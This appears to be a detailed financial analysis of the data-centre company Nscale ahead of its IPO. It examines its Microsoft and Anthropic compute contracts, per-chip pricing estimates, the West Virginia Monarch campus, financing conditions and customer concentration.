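Investors have not accepted the IPO valuation that Nscale's managers wanted, despite the company's order book. The conversion price of Nvidia's notes depends on the IPO, so Nvidia did not set a high price in September for other investors to follow. This suggests that investors were already allowing for the risk that many of the contracts will never turn into revenue.

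Rothschild & Co Redburn made a similar point about Nscale's listed competitors in September, when it recommended selling their shares and warned that their growth depends closely on the availability of funding, 金融界 reports. Funding seems a more serious concern than demand for Nscale too. Its main customers appear to want the computing capacity, but Nscale may not be able to pay to build it if Nvidia reduces its support.

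### What Huang's departure could change

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately* that Kress took over after Huang's resignation in November while Nvidia's board looked for a permanent successor. For Nscale, the main question is whether Nvidia will keep investing in neoclouds at the same pace. According to Dina, The Information reported that Nvidia's deals with Nscale and Firmus depend on this.

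Patience expects little to change for Nvidia's customers in the short term, because Nvidia plans its products years ahead and demand does not depend on who runs the company. He also points out that Huang was its chief dealmaker, a role a finance chief cannot easily take over. Nscale could therefore keep receiving chips but find it harder to get new investment or guarantees.

Gioino (2026) says in *'That Nvidia guarantee is not worth what it was'* that neoclouds have the most to lose. The quotation in the title is hard to apply to a guarantee Nvidia has already signed, because such a guarantee loses value only if Nvidia becomes less able to pay. It makes more sense for guarantees still under discussion, such as the one for Anthropic's building in West Virginia.

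Without that guarantee, Nscale would probably have to pay more to borrow. Each extra percentage point of interest on $5.5 billion of debt would cost it $55 million a year, which it could perhaps absorb once Anthropic was paying for a full service. If lenders refused to finance the building at all, Nscale would be in much more trouble, because it could not install the chips Anthropic has agreed to rent.

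## Microsoft's contracts

Microsoft provided most of Nscale's revenue in 2025 and has signed contracts with it worth about $43.8 billion, slightly less than Anthropic's agreement. 金融界, citing the September filing, reports that Microsoft signed these contracts from late 2025 onwards and that they run until 2033. Nscale must supply Microsoft with AI chips in Texas, Portugal and Norway. Nscale also planned a site in England, but Microsoft pulled out of that project in October 2026.

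### The announced sites

Nscale announced the Texas site on 15 October 2025. The deal was its fourth with Microsoft in two months, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Cuts Fourth Nscale Deal With Texas AI Data Center* (2025). The same day, Nscale (2025) said the whole programme would include about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which Dell would help deliver. The figures for the four sites add up to 191,600, so Nscale seems to have rounded up.

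Microsoft ordered more chips in 2026, from Nvidia's newer Rubin generation. Nscale (2026) announced in April that it would add more than 30,000 at Narvik, Norway. In May, The Next Web (2026) reported that Nscale had also committed more than 66,000 to Sines, Portugal. The orders brought the announced total to about 288,000 chips, or about 265,000 without the English site.

| Site | Chips for Microsoft | Planned date | Position in late 2026 |
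|---|---|---|---|
| Ward County, Texas | about 104,000 GB300 | from third quarter of 2026 | Contract continues, start of service unconfirmed |
| Sines, Portugal | about 12,600 GB300 | from first quarter of 2026 | Probably in service |
| Narvik, Norway | about 52,000 GB300 | campus complete by end of 2026 | Late |
| Loughton, England | about 23,000 GB300 | from first quarter of 2027 | Microsoft withdrew |
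| Narvik expansion | more than 30,000 Rubin | 2027 | Not yet due |
| Sines expansion | more than 66,000 Rubin | from late 2027 | Not yet due |

### What Microsoft pays per chip

Dividing $43.8 billion by 200,000 chips gives $219,000 per chip. Over a five-year term of 43,800 hours, that is $5 per GPU-hour (one chip used for one hour).

This probably overstates the price of a GB300, because the $43.8 billion almost certainly includes the Rubin chips. Nscale announced both Rubin orders months before it filed. Including them would also explain the 2033 end date. Five-year contracts for the original sites would mostly end in 2031 or 2032, but the Sines expansion doesn't start until late 2027. The Energy Mag's *Nvidia-Backed Nscale Touts $103 Billion Contract Book Ahead of IPO* reports that Nscale's contracts last 5.7 years on average. A contract of that length at Sines would end in 2033.

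| Chips counted | Contract length | Price per chip | Price per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 5 years | $219,000 | $5.00 |
| 288,000 | 5 years | $152,000 | $3.47 |
| 288,000 | 5.7 years | $152,000 | $3.05 |

These prices apply only if Microsoft pays the full $43.8 billion and uses every chip for every hour of the term. If it paid for all the hours but used only 70% of them, the $3.47 in the second row would rise to about $4.96 per hour used.

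Press estimates from 2025 suggest a lower price for the GB300. The Financial Times valued the Texas and Portugal contracts at up to $14 billion, or about $120,000 per chip. European Business Magazine's *Nscale Strikes $14 Billion Microsoft Deal as It Pushes Toward an IPO* gives $6.2 billion for the 52,000 chips in Norway, almost the same price per chip. SiliconANGLE (2025) puts the whole programme of 200,000 chips at up to $24 billion, again $120,000 each.

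The three figures are probably not independent, which would explain why they agree so closely. The Financial Times based its $14 billion figure on the price per chip in comparable contracts, according to National Technology News' *Nscale strikes multi-billion Microsoft deal for Nvidia AI chips*. The Norwegian contract was an obvious one to use.

If $120,000 per GB300 is right, the original 191,600 chips were worth about $23 billion. That leaves almost $21 billion for about 96,000 Rubin chips, or about $217,000 each. A Rubin chip would then cost Microsoft about 80% more than a GB300, which is plausible for a faster chip that also uses more power.

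Microsoft may pay less than $43.8 billion. Rijo describes the Microsoft and Anthropic contracts as worth "up to" $88.4 billion together, so part of that sum may depend on conditions, though it is unclear whether any apply to Microsoft.

### Which sites are running

#### Texas

The Texas site matters most to Nscale's near-term revenue. At $120,000 per chip over five years, Microsoft would pay about $2.5 billion a year for the full site, or $208 million a month. That monthly payment would exceed Nscale's revenue from all its customers in the whole third quarter of 2026, which was about $167 million.

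Most of the Texas chips were probably not running when Nscale filed in September. Nscale closed the loan for the site's equipment on 31 August, two months into the quarter when service was due to start. It had about 25,000 chips running across all its sites, less than a quarter of the number planned for Texas alone.

Nscale may have switched on part of the site since then. Its active contracts grew by $3.8 billion between the end of August and the November amendment, which would correspond to about 32,000 GB300 chips. Texas is the most likely source of such a large increase, though no report has confirmed it.

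#### Portugal

Nscale planned to start serving Microsoft from Sines in early 2026, and its accounts suggest that it did. A full quarter of service from 12,600 chips would bring in about $75 million, which would explain much of the rise in Nscale's revenue in the first half of 2026.

#### Norway

Nscale no longer expects to complete the Narvik campus by the end of 2026, according to National Technology News' *Nscale raises $790m for AI datacentre buildout in Norway*. The campus should eventually have 230 megawatts of capacity. The $790 million financing appears to cover half of that, because Nscale can double it to add another 115 megawatts.

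The Rubin expansion probably depends on this extra money. The Texas plans imply that a GB300 needs about 2.3 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment. At that rate, Microsoft's original 52,000 chips would need 120 megawatts, slightly more than the first half of the campus can supply. The 30,000 Rubin chips would then have to go in the second half.

*Microsoft reportedly quits Nscale's UK data centre before IPO* (Dina, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Nscale's flagship Norwegian site was six months late. Only 6.4 of a planned 30 megawatts were running, enough for about 2,800 GB300 chips. The report could be referring to the first part of Narvik or to an older Nscale site in Norway, which SiliconANGLE also put at 30 megawatts.

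#### England

The Loughton site, in Essex near London, failed for lack of electricity. Nscale had planned to open it in early 2027 with 50 megawatts, but the authorities told it not to expect a power supply until the 2030s. Microsoft confirmed on 19 October that it had pulled out, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft pulled out of AI data centre deal with a U.K. startup* (2026). Nscale said the power shortage did not affect its other Microsoft contracts and it was still looking for another way to power the site.

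Tech.eu's *Microsoft "minor contract" loss, says Nscale key investor* (2026) reported that the chief executive of Aker, one of Nscale's largest shareholders, called the lost contract "minor". He was probably referring to Loughton. At $120,000 per chip, that contract would have been worth about $2.8 billion, which is 6% of Microsoft's total but about nine times Nscale's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

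Nscale's total contract value still rose by $2.4 billion between the September filing and the November amendment. If Nscale counted Loughton in the first figure and removed it from the second, it must have added about $5 billion of other business. There is no published breakdown of the increase and no updated total for Microsoft.

### What Microsoft buys

Microsoft rents ready-to-use computing capacity from Nscale. Nscale provides the building, power, cooling and network, and buys the chips, partly with loans secured by the chips. In February it arranged one such loan, for $1.4 billion, to equip sites in Norway, Portugal, Iceland and the UK (Nscale, 2026). Microsoft can use the capacity for its own work or sell it to customers of Azure, its cloud service, as it planned to do at Loughton.

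Nscale pays the upfront cost and takes the risk that the chips will be worth little when the contract ends. In return, Microsoft pays enough to cover Nscale's interest and, if the project goes well, leave it a profit.

Nscale itself leases the Texas site from Ionic Digital, a cryptocurrency miner that is moving machines off the site to make room. Nscale will pay about $2 billion over ten years, according to The Energy Mag's *Nscale Wins $14B Microsoft AI Deal, Secures Texas Site* (2025). The lease is "triple-net", so Nscale also pays the property taxes, insurance and maintenance. This is probably the lease that Nvidia reportedly guarantees in part.

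Nscale's rent in Texas is about $1,900 a year for each of Microsoft's chips, and Microsoft would pay Nscale about $24,000 a year per chip. Most of Nscale's costs there are therefore likely to be for the chips, other equipment, power and interest.

Nscale's lease probably lasts longer than Microsoft's contracts. If the lease began in 2026, it would run until 2036, at least three years after the last Microsoft contract ends. Nscale would owe about $600 million in rent for those years and would need Microsoft to renew or another customer to move in. The original chips would be about seven years old by then, so a new customer might want Nscale to replace them.

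### Payment, delay and cancellation

Rijo notes that the prospectus includes the terms of Nscale's largest customer contracts, but press accounts of it give few details of Microsoft's. Several important points remain unreported:

- whether Microsoft pays anything in advance
- whether it has to pay for capacity it does not use
- what Nscale owes Microsoft if a site opens late
- when Microsoft can cancel, and what it would then have to pay

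Microsoft probably starts paying for each batch of chips once Nscale has installed and tested it. Nscale announced a "phased delivery" in Texas, and its revenue is still tiny compared with the value of the contracts it has signed. However, Microsoft could have paid something in advance.

Microsoft's contract with IREN, another neocloud that began as a cryptocurrency miner, is one example of such terms. IREN announced in November 2025 that Microsoft would pay $9.7 billion over five years for GB300 capacity, including 20% in advance. Microsoft can cancel if IREN misses its delivery dates. If Nscale also received 20% in advance, it would get about $2.5 billion for Texas, more than the $1.85 billion it can borrow for the site's equipment.

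Microsoft most likely has to pay for the Texas capacity even if it leaves the chips idle. Nscale's loan for the site has an investment-grade rating, which would be hard to get if the main customer could stop paying whenever it needed less computing. Nvidia's lease guarantee would help keep the site open, but it would not replace Microsoft's payments. The rating is weaker evidence of what happens if Nscale falls behind schedule, because the lenders release the loan in stages.

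### The disputed option in Texas

When Nscale announced the Texas site, it described a possible second phase of 700 megawatts, starting in late 2027. Microsoft had an option on that phase, meaning it could buy the capacity on agreed terms but was not obliged to. The second phase would have been almost three times the size of the first.

Microsoft decided not to take the extra capacity, but its existing Texas contract continues, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Passed on Nscale's Texas AI Expansion Option, Reuters Reports* (2026). Lee (2026) also reported the decision in *Nscale's US$35 billion IPO faces fresh uncertainty*. The Financial Times first disclosed it, and Reuters then confirmed it with a person familiar with the matter.

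On 5 November 2026, as these reports appeared, Nscale corrected its October 2025 announcement, saying it had been wrong to describe Microsoft as holding an option on the second phase. The correction is hard to reconcile with the press reports that Microsoft turned down the option. Perhaps the companies discussed a second phase without agreeing binding terms, and people on both sides called it an option.

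On either account, Microsoft did not cancel any capacity it had agreed to rent. But Nscale left the error uncorrected for more than a year, while it raised billions of dollars and filed for its IPO. Investors who relied on the announcement would have thought Microsoft had a firmer interest in expanding the site than Nscale now says it had.

### Microsoft's withdrawal from Monarch

Microsoft also considered renting capacity at Monarch, the West Virginia campus where Nscale now plans to serve Anthropic. On 17 March 2026 Nscale (2026) announced that it was buying the site's owner and had signed a letter of intent with Microsoft for up to 1.35 gigawatts. Microsoft would have received the capacity in stages from late 2027. The plan combined several years of computing services with a long-term lease of the data centres.

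The letter of intent covered about 430,000 Rubin chips, according to The Next Web's *Nscale signs 1.35GW Microsoft LOI for a West Virginia AI campus* (2026). That is far more than Microsoft has ordered from Nscale at all other sites combined. At roughly $217,000 per chip, the deal would have been worth about $93 billion, more than twice the value of Microsoft's signed contracts.

Microsoft dropped out of talks to rent capacity at Nscale's Monarch site over the summer, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in *Google and Microsoft were in talks for Nscale compute deal* (Capelouto, 2026). Microsoft was reviewing its data centres and how many of them should generate their own power. That review could have counted against Monarch, which Nscale plans to run entirely on gas generators, off the public grid. Google also discussed renting the capacity but dropped out after reviewing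 its own computing needs and spending.

Capelouto relies on one unnamed source, and Microsoft declined to comment. But Anthropic's August agreement for the 460-megawatt first building shows that Microsoft did not take that part of the campus. Some later articles, including Dina's in October, still mention Microsoft's letter of intent as if it were current. The companies may never have formally ended it.

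A letter of intent records a deal that two companies hope to make, usually before they have agreed on the price, the delivery dates and what happens if something goes wrong. Some parts can be binding, such as a promise to keep the talks secret, but either side can normally withdraw from the deal itself. *Microsoft's Monarch Option*, by measuredai, describes Microsoft's letter as non-binding, and there is no report that Microsoft paid anything to withdraw.

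Microsoft could not normally leave a signed contract without paying just because its plans had changed, but a contract protects Nscale much less when Nscale cannot deliver. Nscale could not provide a powered data centre at Loughton on time, so Microsoft may have had the right to leave even if it had signed a binding agreement.

Nscale does not appear to have counted the Monarch letter in its total contract value of $43.8 billion. The September filing lists about 461,000 active and contracted chips. Microsoft's other orders account for about 288,000 of these, or 265,000 if Nscale had already removed Loughton, so the total cannot include the letter's 430,000 chips. Microsoft's withdrawal therefore did not reduce the contract value.

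Anthropic has taken only the first of three planned buildings. If the others are the same size, the three would total about 1.38 gigawatts, so Microsoft's letter probably covered all three. Microsoft could still rent the remaining two, but Nscale has announced no contract with Microsoft for either.

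## Anthropic's agreement for the West Virginia campus

On 25 August 2026 Anthropic signed four agreements to rent computing capacity at Monarch, the West Virginia campus that Microsoft had considered earlier in the year. The agreements are worth up to $44.6 billion over six years. Nscale has not yet raised the money to build or equip the data centre, and Anthropic can end the agreements if Nscale misses a deadline for raising it.

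The deal became public when Aker, an Nscale shareholder, disclosed in a regulatory announcement that Nscale had won a contract worth roughly $45 billion, and Reuters identified Anthropic as the customer, according to Data Centre Review's *Anthropic reportedly behind Nscale’s $45bn AI compute contract*. Nscale named Anthropic and described the main terms in its September filing.

### What "up to $44.6 billion" means

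Anthropic is to get about 460 megawatts of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems. Data centre companies usually state capacity in megawatts because the power supply limits how many chips a building can run. The Energy Mag's *Anthropic Secures 460 MW at Nscale Campus in $45 Billion Deal* compares 460 megawatts with the electricity demand of about 345,000 American homes.

The $44.6 billion is a maximum. The amount Nscale collects depends on whether it delivers the capacity and keeps the service available, according to EconoTimes' *Bloomberg Reports Anthropic, Nscale Talks on Second Computing Deal* (2026). Under one of the four agreements, no payment for a block of capacity is due until Anthropic accepts it. Usually, the supplier first tests the chips and network under heavy load, and the customer accepts the capacity if the results meet an agreed standard.

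Spread evenly over six years, the maximum comes to about $7.4 billion a year, or $620 million a month. If Nscale delivered everything six months late and the end date stayed fixed, it would lose about $3.7 billion. If 2% of the chips were out of order on an average day and Anthropic paid only for working ones, Nscale would lose about $150 million a year. The reported terms do not include the actual formula for either case.

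It is also unclear why there are four agreements. They may cover separate blocks that enter service one after another. If the blocks were equal, each would be 115 megawatts, and Anthropic's payments would rise by about $155 million a month each time it accepted one. Nscale could then earn money from the first block while still finishing the last.

ITPro's *Reports* cites CNBC's sources as saying that service should start at the end of 2027. A six-year term would then end in late 2033, or in 2034 for any blocks that start later and have their own six-year terms. No report mentions Anthropic paying in advance, so Nscale probably has to fund the whole project until the first block passes its test.

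### The value per megawatt

The contract is worth about $97 million per megawatt, or $16 million per megawatt each year. That has to pay for the chips, servers, network, building, power plant and staff. It probably covers electricity too, although some data centre contracts charge for that separately.

The figure is therefore not comparable with ordinary data centre rent. Nscale's own lease in Ward County, Texas, costs it less than $1 million a year per megawatt, because the landlord there does not supply the chips.

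Price per chip is a better basis for comparing the agreement with Microsoft's. If Anthropic gets as many chips per megawatt as Microsoft's letter of intent for Monarch specifies, it would receive about 147,000 chips and pay about $304,000 for each, or $5.80 per GPU-hour. Microsoft's other Rubin orders work out to about $217,000 per chip, or $4.95 per GPU-hour over five years.

Anthropic may be paying more because Nscale has to build a power plant as well as a data centre, or because Anthropic is a riskier customer than Microsoft. But the gap could also come from errors in the estimates. Nscale reportedly has contracts for about 194,000 Rubin chips, which would leave fewer than 100,000 for Anthropic after Microsoft's orders and make Anthropic's price per chip much higher. The estimate of 147,000 chips for Anthropic fits better with the growth in Nscale's total order for GPUs of all kinds.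 That total rose by about 172,000 between August and the September filing, a period in which Nscale signed both Anthropic and the robot maker Figure.

#### What it costs to build

The Next Web reported in August that planning documents put the cost of the full campus, with its power plant, at about $71 billion, including $47 billion for chips. The campus in those documents has three buildings and 1.35 gigawatts of capacity, according to Channel Insider's *Anthropic Inks $45B Cloud Computing Deal With Nscale Ahead of IPO*. The table compares a share of that cost proportional to Anthropic's 460 megawatts with what Nscale now expects to need.

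| Item | Total for 460 megawatts | Per megawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's maximum payments over six years | $44.6 billion | $97 million |
| Funding Nscale needs, November amendment | at least $30 billion | at least $65 million |
| Proportional share of the campus cost | about $24 billion | $53 million |
| Chips within that share | about $16 billion | $35 million |

Nscale's figure is about $6 billion higher than the proportional share. The first building on a new site usually bears the cost of infrastructure that later buildings share, such as roads, a gas connection and the first part of the power plant. Nscale also has to pay interest during construction, before Anthropic pays anything, and the planning documents may not include that interest.

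The margin between cost and revenue is fairly thin. If Nscale borrowed the whole $30 billion at 7% interest and repaid it in equal annual payments over the six-year contract, it would owe lenders about $6.3 billion a year. Anthropic would pay it at most $7.4 billion a year, leaving no more than about $1.1 billion for fuel, staff, repairs, taxes and profit.

Fuel would use up little of this margin. Running 460 megawatts of gas generators all year would cost roughly $120 million if gas cost $3.50 per million British thermal units. A six-month delay would cost much more, since the $3.7 billion of lost revenue would wipe out more than three years of the margin.

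When the contract ended, Nscale would still own the building, the power plant and six-year-old chips. It could also repay the debt on the building and power plant over a longer period, since both should last for decades. But most of the money goes on chips, and lenders usually want a chip loan repaid before the customer's contract ends.

### The campus and its power plant

Nscale announced in March 2026 that it was buying Monarch along with its developer, American Intelligence & Power Corporation. The energy company Fidelis New Energy and the investment firm 8090 Industries backed the sellers, according to Nscale (2026). 8090 also co-led Nscale's funding round that month, so it had an interest on both sides of the purchase. Neither the announcement nor later press reports give the price.

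The site covers up to 2,250 acres, or about nine square kilometres. It will run on a microgrid, a small electricity network with its own generators, so Nscale avoids the long wait for grid power that ended the Loughton project. But Nscale has to build a large power plant alongside the data centre, and Anthropic needs both to be working before it can use the site.

Caterpillar is to supply natural gas generators from its G3500 series, according to a company release that AAP carried. Nscale plans to have 2 gigawatts of generating capacity by the first half of 2028 and about 8 gigawatts, roughly the output of eight large nuclear reactors, in 2031.

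Press reports sometimes confuse these figures with Anthropic's capacity. 东方财富网 describes the first 2 gigawatts as computing capacity, but Nscale's March announcement calls it power capacity. The three planned buildings need only about 1.35 gigawatts of it. Some of the rest is probably for spare generators, because a campus with no grid connection needs enough generators to keep running while some are under repair. Anthropic's 460 megawatts is less than 6% of the 8 gigawatts Nscale hopes to reach.

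Anthropic's service should start at the end of 2027, up to six months before Nscale expects to finish the first 2 gigawatts of generating capacity. This need not delay the service, because a plant made of many small generators can start in stages. The largest G3500 models produce about 2.5 megawatts each, so Anthropic's building would need about 184 of them plus spares, out of roughly 800 for the full 2 gigawatts.

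#### Permits, builders and progress

Nscale describes Monarch as the first state-certified AI microgrid in the United States. West Virginia created its certification programme in 2025 to attract data centres, partly by limiting local governments' power to block them. Certification does not replace an air pollution permit, which a gas plant of this size would normally need before construction. No report gives the status of Monarch's air permit.

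The staff of American Intelligence & Power joined Nscale when it bought the company, and they will help develop the campus. They belong to a new energy division in Houston under Daniel Shapiro, Nscale's chief power officer. Nvidia supplies the data centre's reference design, a standard plan for arranging its systems, power and cooling. Nscale has not publicly named a main construction contractor.

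Construction will employ 4,375 workers, according to Channel Insider. Mason County has about 25,000 residents, so most of these workers will probably come from elsewhere, and Nscale will have to compete with other data centre projects for electricians. The finished campus should have 645 permanent jobs on site.

There is no public account of how far the work has progressed. Nscale may have started to prepare the land, but it still lacked the money for construction at the end of October, so it could not have paid for much of the building by then.

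### The financing condition

In September Nscale disclosed that it had no binding commitments for the financing it expected to need to fulfil the Anthropic agreements. The November amendment put the amount still needed at $30 billion or more (Dina, 2026, *Huang told Nscale to ‘try less sleep’*). Between the two filings, the Financial Times pointed out that Anthropic can withdraw if the financing for the first building is not in place by a set deadline (Dina, 2026).

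A binding commitment obliges a lender to provide the money once the borrower meets agreed conditions, such as having permits and a signed construction contract. Before committing, lenders often express interest or agree on outline terms but can still withdraw. Nscale may therefore have been in serious talks with lenders in September even though it had no commitments.

#### When the deadline might be

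No report gives the date of the deadline. Nscale may never have published it, since the SEC lets companies black out commercially sensitive terms in the contracts they attach to a filing.

The construction schedule suggests roughly when the financing deadline would fall. A large data centre usually takes at least a year to build, so Nscale would need the money for the building and power plant by early 2027 to start service at the end of that year. A much later deadline would not protect Anthropic, because Nscale would already be certain to start late. The money for chips could come later, as Nvidia will not deliver them until the building is nearly ready.

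If the deadline is in early 2027, the IPO delay is badly timed, because a listing in March or later might come too late to help. Anthropic could agree to extend the deadline, and probably would if Nscale were close to signing with lenders, but it could ask for a lower price in return.

#### What Nscale has raised so far

As of 4 December, Nscale had not announced any financing specifically for Monarch. It must spend its Ward County and Madison loans mainly on equipment for those sites. It can probably use the money from the convertible notes more freely, but its other sites need money too.

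Nvidia's possible guarantee is the only financing for Monarch that companies are known to have discussed in detail. Bloomberg confirmed the talks in late October and reported that the support would help cover the campus's electricity and construction costs. The Information described a narrower guarantee that would cover only the value of the 460-megawatt building. If Bloomberg is right, Nvidia might also support the power plant, which lenders could find harder to value than a data centre because it has no grid connection to sell its electricity through.

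Nscale is seeking this money in a difficult market. Shares in CoreWeave and Nebius fell 28% and 27% in the month before 20 October because investors worried about heavy debt, according to CNBC figures cited by EconoTimes. Nscale's chief operating officer, Justin Osofsky, has slowed hiring until the IPO is complete, 东方财富网 reported in December. Slower hiring saves too little to matter for a $30 billion project, but it suggests that cash is tight.

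#### Talks on a second building

Anthropic and Nscale were discussing a second agreement in October, again for 460 megawatts and about $45 billion. Neither has announced a deal. A second building would bring Nscale's funding needs for Monarch to as much as $60 billion, although it might cost less than the first because the two would share some infrastructure.

Anthropic would risk little by agreeing to a second building before the first was paid for, as long as the new agreement had the same financing condition. It would also get a claim on more capacity if Nscale succeeded. A second agreement would add to Nscale's order book before the IPO, but it would be weak evidence that lenders were ready to pay for either building.

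### Other grounds for termination

Anthropic can also cancel if Nscale fails to start service on time, according to 东方财富网. Nscale could therefore raise all the money it needs by the financing deadline and still lose the contract if generators or Nvidia's chips arrived late, or if construction took longer than planned.

李 reports in *AI数据中心“新贵”Nscale IPO* that the agreements also contain milestones and strict standards for continuous computing supply, and that Anthropic may be able to cancel if Nscale misses either. Milestones in a project like this typically include starting construction, connecting power and handing over each block of chips. Customers often allow extra time after a missed date and charge the supplier for the delay before they can cancel. It is unclear whether Anthropic's agreements work this way.

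The supply standard matters after service begins. It probably requires a certain share of the capacity to work for a certain share of the time. At 99.5% uptime, for example, the service could be down for about 44 hours a year. Anthropic can lose more time than the outage itself lasts, because training a large model uses thousands of chips together and an interruption may force the company to repeat some of the work.

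Monarch's separate power system could make such a standard harder to meet. Most data centres take power from the grid and keep generators for emergencies. At Monarch, the generators are the main supply, so Nscale needs spare generators, batteries or both in case one fails. A broken gas pipeline could stop all the generators at once unless Nscale had a second source of fuel.

Lenders probably worry more about the supply standard than about the early milestones. If Anthropic cancelled over a missed milestone before most of the chips had arrived, Nscale would have drawn only part of the loans. But if Anthropic cancelled in 2029 because of repeated outages, Nscale would have spent all the money and still owe most of it. Lenders will want to know how bad the service must get before Anthropic can cancel, and how long Nscale has to fix it.

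### How lenders and customers wait for each other

Lenders want a firm contract before they commit money to a data centre, but Anthropic's contract becomes firm only once Nscale has the financing. The condition protects Anthropic, which could otherwise be stuck waiting for a building that Nscale could not afford, when it might have rented capacity elsewhere.

Developers of power stations and pipelines have long faced the same problem, and they usually solve it by having all the contracts take effect together. The customer signs first, with a right to withdraw if the financing does not arrive. Lenders then negotiate based on that contract and set their own conditions. On the closing day, the customer's contract and the lenders' commitment satisfy each other's conditions. The financing deadline in the Anthropic agreements is therefore fairly normal, although $30 billion is an unusually large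 sum for a company of Nscale's size.

Lenders also commonly sign a separate agreement with the customer. If the developer breaks the contract, the customer must, before cancelling, notify the lenders and give them time to fix the problem or bring in another operator. This makes the customer's right to terminate much less risky for lenders. Nvidia's proposed role at Monarch, which includes taking temporary control of the site and finding a new tenant, would serve a similar purpose.

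#### Who puts in money first

Lenders rarely finance a whole project. If they covered 70% to 80% of the $30 billion, Nscale would have to raise the other $6 billion to $9 billion. The convertible notes and a $3 billion IPO would bring in about $6.4 billion, just enough to cover the low end of that range if Nscale spent nothing on its other sites. This is probably why the IPO matters so much to the Anthropic project, even though it would raise only a tenth of the total.

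Anthropic could reduce the gap by paying in advance. If it paid 20%, as Microsoft agreed to in its contract with IREN, Nscale would receive about $8.9 billion. Anthropic would then take on much of the risk that the financing condition protects it from, so it would probably want a lower price or a claim on the equipment.

Another common solution is a guarantee from a stronger company. In August 2025, Google agreed to guarantee part of the lease payments that Fluidstack, another neocloud, owed to the data centre company TeraWulf. In return, Google received the right to buy TeraWulf shares. TeraWulf later borrowed billions of dollars to build the site. Nvidia's guarantee would help Nscale in a similar way.

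Nscale will probably borrow in several parts, with separate loans for the building, the power plant and the chips. Nvidia's guarantee could secure the first of these early in 2027. Nscale could arrange the chip loans closer to delivery, when lenders could see a partly finished building and would face less risk of a long delay. This works only if Anthropic's deadline allows the money to arrive in stages. Securing commitments for the full $30 billion by a single date would be much harder.

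#### The Texas loan as a precedent

Nscale has already used one large customer contract to get a loan. It announced its Texas agreement with Microsoft in October 2025 and closed the $1.85 billion equipment loan for the site ten and a half months later. If the Monarch financing takes as long, Nscale would have it in July 2027, probably too late to finish the building by the end of that year.

Monarch is also harder to finance. Nscale rented the Texas site from a company that already had power there, but at Monarch it has to build both the data centre and the power plant, and it needs at least 16 times as much money. The Texas loan shows that lenders will accept Nscale as an operator when a customer as strong as Microsoft is paying, but it is only weak evidence that they will fund Monarch.

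### What Anthropic's ability to pay contributes

Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, according to The Next Web. Nscale's contract would cost Anthropic less than 1% of that each year, but lenders will care more about how much cash Anthropic has left after its other commitments than about its valuation.

Anthropic has agreed to computing deals worth $50 billion with Fluidstack and $45 billion with SpaceX, among others. One estimate in September put the total value of the deals it had secured in eleven months at $517 billion. Nscale's contract is about 9% of this. If the deals lasted six years on average, Anthropic would owe about $86 billion a year, so it would need its revenue to keep growing quickly or investors to keep funding it. Some of the other deals may also let Anthropic leave if the supplier fails, which would reduce the amount it is firmly committed to pay.

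Anthropic seems to need the capacity. According to EconoTimes, it said earlier in 2026 that growing use of Claude, its AI model, was straining its infrastructure. Its talks about a second building also suggest that it wants Monarch to succeed. But Anthropic has deals with other suppliers it could turn to if Nscale is late, and if computing prices fall before the financing deadline, it would have a reason to use its right to cancel.

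Anthropic's finances therefore only partly help Nscale get financing now. A lender may be confident that Anthropic can pay $7.4 billion a year and still refuse to lend because Anthropic might never have to pay. Once Nscale has the financing and has delivered working chips, Anthropic would have few ways to leave the agreement, and lenders would depend on its ability to keep paying until 2033.

That matters most for the chips, which account for more than half the cost and lose value much faster than the building. Nvidia's guarantee, as The Information describes it, would not cover them. Chip lenders would have to rely mainly on Anthropic, a young company without Microsoft's long record of profits, and would probably charge more for that risk. An Anthropic IPO would help by raising cash and giving lenders regular accounts to examine. If it happens before Nscale has to borrow for the chips, it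 could benefit Nscale almost as much as Nscale's own IPO.

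## How concentrated Nscale's contracts and revenue are

Anthropic and Microsoft together accounted for about 85% of Nscale's contract value at the end of August 2026. Revenue came from a different mix of customers, because Anthropic's service does not start until late 2027 and most of Microsoft's sites were not yet open. One customer provided almost three-quarters of Nscale's revenue in 2025, and one that Nscale has not named provided 52% in the first half of 2026.

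### Who holds the contracts

| Customer | Contract value, 31 August 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | up to $44.6 billion | 43% |
| Microsoft | up to $43.8 billion | 42% |
| Everyone else | about $15.0 billion | 15% |
| Total | $103.4 billion | 100% |

The stated values of the Microsoft and Anthropic contracts are both maximums. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes the September filing's figure for Microsoft as "up to approximately" $43.8 billion, the same wording used for Anthropic. If Anthropic left, Microsoft would account for about 74% of the remaining total.

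In October, Anthropic and Nscale were discussing a second $45 billion contract. Added to the August figures, it would raise Anthropic's share to 60% and the two buyers' combined share to 90%.

Only two of the other customers are publicly linked to large current contracts. The robot maker Figure has committed at least $3.5 billion, and Nvidia is probably the tenant in a $1.2 billion capacity lease. If the total includes both, about $10.3 billion comes from customers not named in any report.

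OpenAI might have been another large customer, but 李 reports that in April 2026 it dropped plans to develop sites with Nscale in Norway and the United Kingdom, and that Microsoft took over the Norwegian project. Nscale still had a customer for that site but became more dependent on Microsoft.

### Figure's contract

Figure will use Nscale's computing power to train Helix, the AI models that control its humanoid robots. Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that advised Nscale on the deal, describes an initial commitment of $3.5 billion and an "intent" to go above $6 billion, so only the $3.5 billion belongs in a contract total. Nscale has not disclosed the size of the stake it is buying in Figure.

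The first chips are due in the second half of 2027 in Barstow, Texas. Barstow is in Ward County, so Figure may be filling part of the second phase there that Microsoft did not take.

Figure's deal allows for up to 100,000 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, but the money committed would pay for far fewer. At the roughly $217,000 per chip that Microsoft seems to be paying, $3.5 billion would cover about 16,000 chips and $6 billion about 28,000. Figure would need a much shorter contract or a much lower price to rent all 100,000 for $6 billion.

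Figure may also struggle to pay. It has raised only $1.9 billion, according to Koetsier in *Figure Commits $3.5 Billion To Nvidia-Backed Nscale*. Spread over 5.7 years, the average length of Nscale's contracts, the $3.5 billion commitment would cost Figure about $610 million a year. The money it has raised would cover about three years of that, and it has already spent some of it. Figure was valued at $39 billion in September 2025, so it can probably raise more, but Nscale is relying on Figure's future investors for payment, which it is not doing with Microsoft.

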